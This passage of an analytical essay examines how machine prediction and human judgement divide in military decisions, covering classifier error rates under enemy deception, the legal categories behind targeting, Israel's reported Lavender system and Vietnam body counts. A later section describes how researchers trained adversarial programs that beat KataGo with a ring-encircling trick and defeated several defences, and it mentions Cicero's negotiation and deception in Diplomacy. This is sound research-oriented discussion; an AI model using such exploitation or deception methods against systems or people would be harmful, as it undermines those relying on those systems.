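This range provides a test of the claim that better prediction makes judgement more valuable. Without a classifier, every contact has a 2 per cent chance of being an attacker, and both captains hold fire. With the classifier, they disagree about every flagged contact. If engineers then cut the false alarms from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, about 95 per cent of flagged contacts would be attackers, and both captains would fire on them. The captains' different views about how bad each error would be therefore affect the decision only while the classifier is moderately accurate. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that an excellent classifier would raise new questions, such as which of five attackers to shoot first. That may well be true, but judgement would still matter less for the original decision about whether to fire.

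*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) reaches a similarly conditional result. It models a choice between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the situation. Judgement, in this model, is the time-consuming work of figuring out what the risky action would be worth in each situation. In the basic model, even a perfect prediction is worth nothing without judgement, because knowing the situation does not help someone who does not know what the risky action would achieve in it. Prediction makes judgement more useful by sparing people the effort of thinking about situations that have not arisen. But if judgement is easy, people can think through every situation in advance, and prediction and judgement become substitutes. If judgement is extremely hard, people take the safe action regardless of the prediction.

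Agrawal and colleagues also speculate that people may be needed most in situations of middling frequency. Common situations are familiar enough that a machine can be programmed to handle them. In the rarest ones, nobody knows anything better than a default, which a machine can follow as well as a person can. This fits poorly with the grid, which assigns the most obscure problems to people. But the speculation depends on having a safe default, and the escorting captain has none, since holding fire could lose the troopship.

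### What deception does to the figures

Now suppose the enemy works out what the classifier responds to, and its pilots start flying along airline routes at airliner speeds and broadcasting civilian identification codes. The classifier then flags only 50 per cent of attackers, but still flags 3 per cent of other aircraft. Of 10,000 contacts, it flags 100 attackers and 294 other aircraft, so the chance that a flagged contact is an attacker falls from 39 to 25 per cent. The other 100 attackers are among the 9,606 unflagged contacts, so the chance that an unflagged contact is an attacker rises from about 0.1 to 1 per cent.

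At 25 per cent, even the captain escorting the troopship should hold fire, but if he does not know about the change, he will go on shooting at flagged contacts. He counts each wrong shot as 1 and each missed attacker as 2. Before the deception, firing at every flagged contact gave a total of 314, with 294 for the wrong shots and 20 for the 10 missed attackers, while never firing would have given 400. After the deception, firing at every flagged contact gives 494, with 294 for the wrong shots and 200 for the missed attackers, so he would do better to switch the classifier off.

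He may also be slow to notice, because the number of flags falls from 484 to 394, about what he would see if half the attackers had withdrawn. To tell the two explanations apart, he would have to know what the unflagged aircraft were, which he may learn only when one of them attacks.

Suppose the defenders adjust the classifier so that it flags 95 per cent of attackers again, but it now also flags 10 per cent of other aircraft. Then only 190 of 1,170 flagged contacts, or 16 per cent, are attackers. Many of the extra false alarms will be real airliners, like the Iranian one the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, so wrong shots will also do more harm on average. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to attack both data and judgement in this way, by corrupting what the machine learns from and by presenting targets that are morally or politically harder to shoot at.

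The computer scientist David Parnas raised a version of this problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his argument that programmers cannot write fire-control software without assumptions about enemy weapons, and that the enemy can change some characteristics of those weapons on the day of battle. He was writing about hand-written rules, but the figure of 95 per cent is also an assumption about how attackers will behave. Parnas added that military software usually became reliable because people repaired it in the field, for example by flying programmers out to Navy ships by helicopter. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

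Most wars last longer, and deception has drawbacks for the enemy too. A pilot who imitates an airliner gives up speed and surprise manoeuvres, and is an easy target once someone recognises the disguise. Much will depend on whether the defenders can find and correct the error faster than the enemy can think of another trick.

### A wider definition of "attacker"

So far "attacker" has meant an aircraft that is about to attack the ship. Suppose the enemy also has aircraft that carry no missiles but track the ship and guide missiles that others fire from far away, and the captain decides to count these as attackers too. (Whether the law allows this is a separate matter.) Say that 100 of the 9,800 "other" aircraft were doing this all along, and that the classifier flagged 10 of them.

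| | Original case | Enemy imitates airliners | Guiding aircraft count as attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per 10,000 contacts | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Share of attackers flagged | 95% | 50% | 67% |
| Share of other aircraft flagged | 3% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Chance that a flagged contact is an attacker | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| Chance that an unflagged contact is an attacker | about 0.1% | about 1% | about 1% |

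The aircraft fly the same courses and the classifier flags the same contacts in the last column as in the first. But in the last column the classifier misses a third of attackers, and an unflagged contact poses as much risk as it did under the deception.

A real staff would not have these figures. It would have to relabel old recordings, and a radar track may not show whether an aircraft was relaying the ship's position. The classifier might also need different inputs, since an aircraft that guides missiles can circle at a distance while one that drops bombs has to approach.

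The captain would also have to estimate again how bad each mistake would be, because the ratios of 3:1 and 1:2 were for a different pair of mistakes. Failing to fire on an aircraft that was guiding a salvo might let the whole salvo in, or it might make no difference if another aircraft could take over. A wrong shot might now hit a neutral patrol plane that was only watching.

The choice to widen the definition has no obvious place among the four parts of a decision. Prediction cannot settle it, because the thing to be predicted must be defined first. It is also more than a judgement about relative harms, since it changes which events count as harms. It does count as judgement in Lindsay's broader sense, which includes meaning as well as preference, but readers who think of judgement only as setting a threshold would miss it.

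### Puzzles, mysteries and strategic surprise

In Pfaff's terms, whether a particular radar contact is an attacker is a puzzle, while whether the enemy has begun to imitate airliners is closer to a mystery. He uses the distinction to divide the work between machines, which compute, classify, predict and match patterns, and people, who understand, judge, set priorities and accept responsibility. He expects AI to help with mysteries by pointing out possibilities and contradictions, but not to remove the uncertainty.

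Pfaff's division between puzzles and mysteries does not match Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between prediction and judgement. The captain's cost ratio is neither a puzzle nor a mystery, because there is no hidden fact to discover. The enemy's intentions are a mystery for Pfaff, but working them out counts as prediction for Goldfarb and Lindsay because it fills in missing information. Much of the difficulty of command is therefore in prediction, where AI is supposed to be strong. Leaving judgement to people would not prevent a headquarters from being wrong about what the enemy will do.

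Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, addresses this kind of error in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026). He argues that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts but will not eliminate strategic surprise. Some of his reasons concern data. Countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, laws and secrecy rules prevent some information from being combined, and adversaries will use AI to produce false information in bulk.

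In a shorter essay, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Brenner gives the example of Cuba in 1962. The United States flew no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that. He thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

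However, people made that mistake without any machine, so it isn't evidence that machines are worse. Under the threshold formula, if missing the missiles would have been disastrous, even a small chance that they were there could have justified a flight. Officials could have seen this without a better prediction by weighing the harm of losing a plane against the harm of being wrong.

Brenner's argument about feedback is harder to answer. He points out that governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. If one side's AI reliably detects preparations for an invasion, the other side has a reason to prepare differently, perhaps with AI of its own. Better forecasting might then provide less warning than its record in quiet years suggests. Brenner also cites the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, who was certain, despite ample evidence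 to the contrary, that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal. A correct warning from a machine might have changed nothing, though that would have been a failure of the people who received it.

Brenner is less convincing about artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI capable of human thought and emotion but more powerful than any human brain. He argues that because it would be humanlike, it would have biases and a point of view, and that anything with a point of view can be surprised. Even so, it might be surprised much less often than people are. Brenner gives good reasons to think that surprise will not end, but he does not compare how often analysts and software would be surprised, which a government choosing between them would want to know.

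### Learning judgement from past choices

All of this assumes that judgement has to come from people. Agrawal and colleagues made the assumption openly in 2018, writing that, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings, AI had no way to work out a person's preferences. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal still held that only people can weigh values and trade-offs. But chatbot developers now routinely train their models on people's choices between alternative answers, and the models learn fairly well what people prefer.

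The same approach could work for the firing threshold. Suppose a ship's records show that a captain always held fire when the chance of an attacker was 30 per cent or less and always fired at 40 per cent or more. His threshold must lie between the two. A program could infer that he treats a missed attacker as between 1.5 and 2.3 times as bad as a wrong shot, even if he has never put it into numbers. It could then apply his standard more consistently than he does when he is tired. So machines can acquire some judgement, and some of those who drew the line between prediction and judgement have become less definite about it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, hold that whether tools for thinking complement judgement depends on the type of tool. In 2022 Lindsay had already asked in the Georgia Tech article whether there are parts of judgement that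 nobody can automate.

Past choices are hard to learn from, though, because each one reflects both how likely the captain thinks an attack is and how bad he thinks each mistake would be. A captain who fires may have thought the contact 80 per cent likely to be an attacker and had a threshold of 75 per cent, or thought it 40 per cent likely and had a threshold of 33 per cent, and the record of the shot would be the same. Logging the probability on his screen helps only if he believed it, and he may also have heard something on the radio that never reached the log. Captains also rarely fire at aircraft, so there are few real cases to learn from. Simulators could supply hundreds, but people may choose differently when nobody will die. A program that copies past choices will also copy the bad ones unless someone marks them as bad, which takes judgement.

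The bigger problem is that the harm of one error relative to the other depends on the mission. A program trained on the decisions of the captain patrolling near the neutral country would apply the same 75 per cent threshold on the ship escorting the troops, where it would be badly wrong. More records of the old mission would only make the program's estimate of the wrong figure more precise. The new captain could correct this by entering the new ratio, but the program would then be applying a human judgement made in advance, much as Goldfarb and Lindsay describe.

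A captain can at least look at a learned threshold and reject it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) is about a less visible arrangement, in which agents built on language models combine data and analyse intelligence long before anyone decides to fire. It argues that human judgement in that part of the process becomes "ineffectual and vacuous", and that human judgement is not serving its purpose if nobody's intentions can explain an outcome. This seems right where the agents' reasoning is hidden, but it would not apply to a captain who could see the figure of 33 per cent and knew what it meant.

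Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur in practice. In the air-defence case, for example, the rates of 95 and 3 per cent depend partly on how readily the engineers set the classifier to flag a contact. If they had set it to flag only 80 per cent of attackers and 0.5 per cent of other aircraft, 160 of 209 flagged contacts, or 77 per cent, would be attackers. Both captains would then fire at every flagged contact, and 40 attackers would go unflagged instead of 10. The engineers would have made part of the captain's judgement for him, even if they had never heard of the troopship. Showing the captain a probability for each contact, instead of a flag, would return that part of the judgement to him, provided the probabilities were accurate and he had time to read them.

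Changes of definition are harder to learn from records than changes in how errors are weighed. Captains who used "attacker" to mean an aircraft about to strike the ship never had to decide whether an aircraft that only provided guidance for missiles counted. Their past choices could show how they weighed a wrong shot against a missed attacker, but someone would still have to decide which aircraft the word covers.

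## Categories that law and orders must define before data can be sorted

When the captain decides whether "attacker" covers an aircraft that only guides missiles, he makes a definitional decision, a decision about what a category includes. Commanders inherit many of their categories from treaties, which set out whom and what armed forces may attack, and from rules of engagement, the orders that further limit when soldiers may fire. The people who wrote these texts could not foresee every case, so they used general words. Someone has to interpret those words before a person or a program can use them to sort data.

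Three of the categories in the table come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept similar rules as customary law. The fourth category comes from the standing rules of engagement that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005.

| Category | Key words | What sensors and records can measure | What someone has to interpret |
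|---|---|---|---|
| Military objective, Article 52(2) | "effective contribution to military action"; "a definite military advantage" | Where an object is, what it is made of, who uses it | Which contributions are effective, and what its loss would achieve on the day |
| Direct participation, Article 51(3) | Civilians lose protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" | What a person carried, where they went and when | How close to the fighting an act must be, and when participation starts and ends |
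| Excessive harm, Article 51(5)(b) | "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" | How many people are likely to be near the target, and the reach of the blast | How many deaths a given advantage can justify |
| Hostile intent | "the threat of imminent use of force" | Speed, heading, distance, visible weapons | Whether the behaviour is a threat, and how soon is imminent |

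An engineer can measure how much weight a road bridge in the contested valley will bear, and a drone can count the tanks that cross it. Destroying the bridge offers a definite advantage if the enemy needs it to bring up reserves. But if the commander plans to send supplies over it next week, destroying it may offer no advantage, and it may no longer qualify as a military objective. An image classifier could not detect the difference, because the commander's plan does not change how the bridge looks.

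States also disagree about what makes an "effective contribution to military action." The United States holds that objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil installations that fund it, can qualify. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many states want a closer link to the fighting. Two armies that trained programs on the same satellite images might therefore need to label the same oil tanker differently.

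The supply trucks in the valley raise a similar problem about their drivers. In guidance from 2009, the ICRC counted a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front as taking a direct part in hostilities, but not one who drives it from a factory to a port. The truck itself is a legitimate target in both cases. A tracking program can record both journeys exactly, but no measurement of the route can show where between the port and the front the driver loses protection from attack.

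### Estimating civilian deaths and judging them excessive

Of the four categories, excessive harm divides most clearly into a part that software can calculate, the expected harm, and a part that it cannot settle, whether that harm is excessive. Before a strike, a planner can enter the weapon, the building and the likely number of people nearby into a program that estimates civilian deaths. These estimates can be badly wrong, but better data or a better model could reduce the errors.

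*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC report by Arthur Holland Michel, describes a June 2015 air strike on a bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, that killed 70 civilians. A program had predicted little harm because its model left out secondary explosions. A military official told investigators that anyone who knew the target was a car-bomb factory should have doubted the figure. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a different weakness in an Israeli tool that used phone signals to estimate how many civilians remained in parts of Gaza. Israel had cut the electricity, and the war had damaged much of the phone network, so people could still be there without a working phone. A commander might wrongly conclude that an area was almost empty.

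Suppose the estimate is perfect, and a strike on the air-defence battery in the valley will kill exactly six farm workers. Many commanders would accept those deaths if the battery were keeping away helicopters that could rescue a surrounded battalion, but hardly any would if the battalion had got out this morning. The treaty contains no numerical rate for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The threshold formula from the air-defence case could use such a rate to produce a decision, but someone would have to set the rate first.

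Past strikes are also hard to use as training data, because the law compares the harm and the advantage that the commander expected before the strike. A strike that killed nobody may have been unlawful because the commander expected forty deaths for almost no gain, and one that killed forty may have been lawful because the commander had good reason to think the building was empty. A developer who labelled strikes as excessive by their death tolls would train the program to apply a different rule from the law's.

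### How a category becomes software

Some categories need very little interpretation. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask how clearly a decision aid's scope is defined. Their example of a tightly scoped tool works out from an image which areas a sniper could see, and everyone agrees on what "visible" means in that case. Holland Michel points out that with most military categories, sensors record properties such as size and speed, and what those properties mean depends on assumptions. In an older missile-warning system, programmers write the assumptions down, for example as limits on altitude and trajectory, and anyone can read them. A machine-learning system compares an object with thousands or millions of recorded missiles, and its assumptions are spread across its internal numbers. People still make several of the important assumptions when they choose and label examples, pick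 the features that stand in for the category, and set a threshold.

Suppose an army wants a program that warns soldiers at a checkpoint of hostile intent. The developers have recordings of 1,000 vehicles (the figures are invented). The occupants of 20 vehicles attacked the soldiers, and the drivers of 10 of those vehicles had ignored a signal to stop. Another 30 drivers ignored the signal. The soldiers fired on their vehicles, and a search found no weapons. Every other driver stopped.

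Developers training a program on recordings of 40 vehicles that failed to stop must decide how to label the 30 that soldiers fired on but whose occupants did not intend to attack. Soldiers may lawfully fire if the facts they know reasonably suggest an imminent attack, so a military lawyer may have approved all 30 shootings. If "hostile" means that a soldier reasonably took the vehicle for a threat, all 40 vehicles get the label, and the program will learn that a driver who fails to stop is hostile 100 per cent of the time. If it means that the occupants intended to attack, only 10 get the label, and the figure is 25 per cent. Studying the recordings more closely cannot settle which definition to use. The choice also affects later data. Soldiers who see "100 per cent" on a screen will fire at drivers whose brakes have failed, and under the first definition each of those shootings adds another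 "hostile" example.

No sensor detects intent, so the program also needs proxies, measurable features that stand in for what the developers want to know. If most past attackers came from one district, the program will rate everyone who lives there as slightly more likely to be hostile. Holland Michel describes an American program called SKYNET that used phone records and locations to find members of al-Qaeda. It gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of membership than many actual members. A reporter who covers an armed group will visit the same places and call the same people as its members, but for different reasons.

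### What Lavender scored

The best-known case of a category turned into software is Lavender, an Israeli system for finding members of armed groups in Gaza. Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, *Lavender*, drew on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in the war that began in October 2023. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that outsiders cannot fully check such reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

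The army decided who counted as a target before it used software to find targets. In earlier wars, the officers said, it had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, and an officer built the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army made every member of the group's military wing a target, whatever their rank. The list became far too long to compile by hand, so the army needed software to do it.

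According to the officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known operatives and looked for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists features that could raise a person's score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. These features may help identify militants in peacetime, but much of Gaza's population left home in the first weeks of the war, and one officer said that people there were changing phones all the time. If Lavender relied on the same features, they would have described a large part of the population, not just militants.

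The data scientists also applied the label "operative" loosely. A source who had worked with them said they trained the program on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and counted civil defence workers as operatives. The source worried that the program would learn civilians' patterns of calls and contacts and then flag other civilians.

On days when too few people scored high enough, officers lowered the threshold for attack because their superiors were shouting for more targets. The list reached 37,000 names at its peak. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the list's length depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When officers set the bar low, the list included police officers and civil defence workers.

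### What the 90 per cent figure measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then approved the system for general use. If the 10 per cent error rate held across all 37,000 names on the list, 3,700 people were marked by mistake, although being listed did not always lead to a strike.

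The check behind this figure covered only people whom Lavender had already flagged, so it could not show how many militants the system missed. It also applied to the threshold in use at the time, and a lower threshold would normally produce more mistakes. The biggest problem is that Abraham describes two different tests of whether a flag was correct. He first reports that the checkers tested for affiliation with Hamas, but later describes the other 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed its police, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing.

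Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lavender flagged 1,000 people and 900 had some affiliation with Hamas, but 200 of those 900 were police officers, clerks and rescue workers. Lavender would be right 90 per cent of the time if any affiliation counts, and 70 per cent if those 200 count as errors. Engineers could raise the first figure to 99 per cent without improving the second.

The human check did not make up for this. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, confirming that the target was a man, because the army assumed any woman on the list was a mistake. In that time he could not find out whether a target was a firefighter, or whether a militant had given him an old phone.

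The officers described a similar shortcut for proportionality. In the first weeks, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said it later cut the limit to five and then raised it again. For some senior commanders, it accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. Abraham compares this with the American war against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten said the limit in that war was typically zero for a low-level commander. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike he expected to kill 15 civilians.

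Both armies had turned "excessive" into a number, and the numbers differ too much for either to have come from the data. The armies also used them differently. Under the American procedure Gersten describes, someone more senior had to weigh any case over the limit. The officers describe an Israeli procedure that didn't require anyone to weigh cases under the limit.

### The Israeli military's reply and later findings

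The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on military operatives, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It denied using AI to identify operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require an assessment of expected civilian harm for every target.

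Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tried to reconcile the opposing accounts. They are partly compatible, because the IDF describes what its directives require while the officers describe what they did. The IDF's denial that it used any prediction is harder to accept. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre explained how a system found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and how his staff set the threshold. But he was describing a 2021 operation and may have meant a different system.

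Even if Lavender was only a database of operatives, someone had to define "operative" before anyone could be entered or an analyst could check an entry. According to the IDF's statement, any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, as is anyone who directly participates in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance is narrower and counts as members only those whose continuing function is to fight. An accountant in Hamas's military wing could therefore be a lawful target under the IDF's rule but a protected civilian under the ICRC's. Under either rule, a firefighter is not a target just because Hamas pays the fire service.

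Legal scholars have since built on the press reports. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin of Leiden University argues that widening the category of operative undermines the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, and that a 20-second check can never satisfy that duty. She notes that much of her argument depends on the reports being accurate. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview from September, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender violated international humanitarian law.

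Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions that each had a legal defence. A loose definition of a target category would have that effect, because every strike could have a named target who fitted the category, and a lawyer reviewing strikes one at a time might never examine the category itself.

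### Intent, success and the body count

Commanders also have to define words that no treaty defines. A commander's intent might read "secure the valley so that aid convoys can use the road". A subordinate has to work out whether "secure" means that no enemy is left in the valley or that no convoy has come under fire for a week. On the first reading, any enemy armoured vehicles in the valley have to be destroyed or driven out. On the second, it may be better to leave them alone as long as they stay away from the road.

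Armies often use a rule of thumb to make such words measurable. US artillery manuals, for example, have treated losses of about 30 per cent as enough to put a unit out of action. A planning program can use that figure, but some units have fought on after heavier losses or collapsed after lighter ones.

Programs that rank plans by their chance of success need a definition of success too. Holland Michel mentions one technical measure, the number of serious or lethal wounds that a warhead's fragments inflict on standing soldiers. This is very different from securing an area while protecting the people who live there. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and heard that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. The prediction was correct, but Croesus had misunderstood which empire it referred to.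 An officer who reads "80 per cent chance of success" on a screen could easily misunderstand what the program counts as success.

The American body count in Vietnam is the standard example of a measure that replaced the goal it was meant to track. The United States wanted a South Vietnam that could survive without American troops, but progress toward that goal was hard to measure. General William Westmoreland's strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so his headquarters counted the dead, and officers' careers came to depend on the count. During Operation Speedy Express in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 10,900 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The Army's inspector general later concluded that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

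Body counts in Vietnam were wrong partly because soldiers could not always tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer and had a reason to report a guerrilla. Estimates of enemy strength also depended on who was defined as the enemy. In 1967 Westmoreland's headquarters and the CIA argued about whether to include part-time village militia. The headquarters wanted to leave them out, which made the enemy look smaller and victory by attrition look nearer. Better sensors and software would have produced a more accurate body count, and commanders might then have trusted it more. But even a perfect count would not have shown whether South Vietnam could survive on its own, because North Vietnam was willing to keep replacing its losses for years.

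American advisers tried to measure something closer to the aim. From 1967 they graded thousands of hamlets every month for security and development, and a computer compiled the results. These grades were probably an improvement, but someone still had to decide what made a hamlet secure.

US Army doctrine now has a procedure, called design methodology, for the work that should come before any measure. The commander and staff first describe their current situation and the one they want. They then frame the problem by working out what stands between the two, and only then choose a broad approach. If events show that they misunderstood the situation, they reframe it. The Army's 2010 manual on the operations process called some problems "ill-structured", meaning that experienced leaders disagree about how to solve them, what the result should look like and whether anyone can achieve it.

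If the staff in the valley frames the problem as enemy armour, it will collect data on vehicles and compare ways of destroying them. If it frames the problem as aid failing to reach the villages, it will want data on the road, the drivers and the local militias, and may find that the vehicles hardly matter. Someone has usually chosen the frame before a planning program starts. A language model could suggest a frame that the staff had missed, which might be its most useful contribution. The choice of frame, like the choice of aim, would still depend on the purpose of the operation.

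### Whether a machine would apply a fixed definition more consistently

B. was troubled by much of the bombing, but he trusted Lavender's statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Tiredness, fear and grief change how people apply a rule, but they don't affect a program. Once someone has fixed a definition, a program might therefore apply it more fairly than people would.

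This is a good argument where the category is simple and somebody has already decided what belongs in it. In 2015 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban compound and attacked it. Holland Michel notes that this happened partly because the list of protected sites had not been loaded into the aircraft's guidance system. A program that checked every target against that list might well have prevented the attack without anybody having to reinterpret the law.

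Lavender was not consistent enough to support B.'s argument. The program may have given identical people identical scores, but officers changed the threshold for classing someone as an operative according to how many targets they had left. A man whose score had not changed could therefore be classed as an operative when the list ran short. B. said that everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October, so grieving soldiers were still setting the threshold.

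Consistency also changes the pattern of mistakes. If ten officers divide the cases equally and one wrongly counts rescue workers as militants, his mistake affects at most a tenth of the cases, and his colleagues may notice that his lists look different. If all ten use a program that has learned the same mistake, it affects every list and none stands out. But an army that discovers the program's mistake can correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with the habits of ten officers.

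Some legal definitions also cannot be fixed in advance as firmly as the argument assumes. A program may correctly detect an enemy soldier who is too badly wounded to fight, but killing that soldier would still be illegal. A programmer can add an exception for the wounded. But the treaty ties military objectives to "the circumstances ruling at the time", so whether the bridge is a military objective can change when the plan does. A building's status can also change when a barracks becomes a school, a possibility that came up again after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A program that consistently applied last month's classifications would be wrong about any target whose status had since changed.

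A fair comparison would give several officers and a program the same files and written definition, then measure how often each agreed with a careful legal review. The check on Lavender included no such comparison, so its 90 per cent figure cannot show whether the machine did better or worse than officers working alone.

### Who may settle a definition

The ICRC holds that people must make legal determinations, such as whether expected harm is excessive, and that technical indicators can never replace those judgements. US policy also requires human judgement over the use of force. The ICRC argues mainly from authority and responsibility, since people must obey the law and answer for breaking it. Holland Michel adds that human reasoning is not mathematical, so a program said to have legal rules built in can only roughly approximate it.

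The argument about ability is weaker than it was in 2021, when Holland Michel conducted his interviews. Language models can now read the treaty and its commentaries, apply the words to new facts and argue either side. A model could probably draft a sensible opinion on the ammunition driver. Such opinions are hard to evaluate because experts disagree about the difficult cases, but this is equally true of opinions written by military lawyers.

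Even if a model wrote better opinions than most of those lawyers, it could not settle what "excessive" means for an army. An army's working definition of a target binds soldiers only if someone with authority has adopted it, just as a judgment drafted entirely by a law clerk has no force until the judge signs it. A government could change who has that authority.

Reserving these decisions for people does little good if they make them without noticing or without the rank to make them. As the officers describe Lavender, people settled the definition at every stage. Data scientists chose the training examples, and officers under pressure moved the threshold. One source recalled that he had, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision and said that such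 decisions "were not made at high levels". To keep control of what counts as a target, commanders would have to treat training labels and thresholds as orders that a senior officer signs and nobody below that officer may change.

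## Trials with a scored answer: games and battle planning

Once a commander has decided what counts as a target and what the operation is for, much of the remaining work is finding a good plan, and evaluators can score plans. AI has its best record against people on tasks that can be scored. The earliest examples are games, where the rules define winning and nobody disputes the result.

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go has far too many positions for a computer to examine them all, so AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched ahead from the suggested moves. It won the second game after playing a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. In the fourth game Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated just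 as unlikely, and the program evaluated the position wrongly for several turns and lost. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in simulated air combat. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot all five times. But the aircraft could use only guns, and the program received its opponent's exact position. It also relied on head-on attacks that the Air Force forbids in training because they risk collision. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubted that the result proved much. According to a note in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, they pointed out that the program had adapted so closely to complex threats that it responded badly to a simpler one. In 2023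 similar software flew a real, modified F-16 against a piloted one, but the Air Force did not disclose who won.

Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, came closer to a commander's situation because it faced people who might be lying. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and no agreement is binding. In 40 online games with 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. A language model wrote its messages, while a separate planner predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games and found that Cicero outplayed people through good tactics but was still poor at persuasion and deception. Even in Diplomacy, players know exactly what they are fighting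 over, because the first to control 18 of the board's 34 supply centres wins.

### How weaker players beat strong Go programs

A program that beats champions can still lose to an opponent who looks for its faults. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that can outplay any human. Their attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it does not play Go well by ordinary standards. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 against KataGo without a computer's help. He thought a human opponent would have spotted the trick quite easily.

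In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. Some stopped the original attack, but the researchers trained new attackers that beat all three. These won 91 per cent of games against a version of KataGo trained on examples of the trick, 81 per cent against one that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence, and 78 per cent against one with a different type of neural network. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

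Defending a program against such attacks should be about as easy in Go as anywhere, because the rules never change and the program can practise against itself millions of times. Researchers still struggled to fix a known weakness there, so a headquarters should assume that its planning software has weaknesses too, and that a high score in ordinary trials will not reveal them. The attackers could practise almost without limit against the program itself, which an enemy may be unable to do. But an enemy might steal a copy or buy a similar product, and the original attack also won some games against other strong Go programs that it had never practised against.

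### Bounded games and unbounded war

Hunter and Bowen do not accept success at games as evidence about command. They agree with two other writers that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy", but think those writers are not pessimistic enough, because they still seem to credit AI with some tactical skill. They object that games, unlike war, are bounded. A Go player cannot add a row to the board or decide halfway through that territory no longer matters, but governments at war make changes like these fairly often.

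This seems right as a description of war, but it is a poor guide to which tasks suit a machine. Go is as bounded as a contest can be, yet KataGo still had a gap that an amateur could exploit. Its performance depended on whether its training had covered the positions that an opponent could bring about. Games also differ in how bounded they are. Hunter and Bowen acknowledge in a note that many manual wargames look beyond battle and take care to simulate friction, the small mishaps that make simple things difficult in war. An umpire in such a game can rule on a move that no designer foresaw, so a machine's success there would be harder to dismiss than AlphaGo's.

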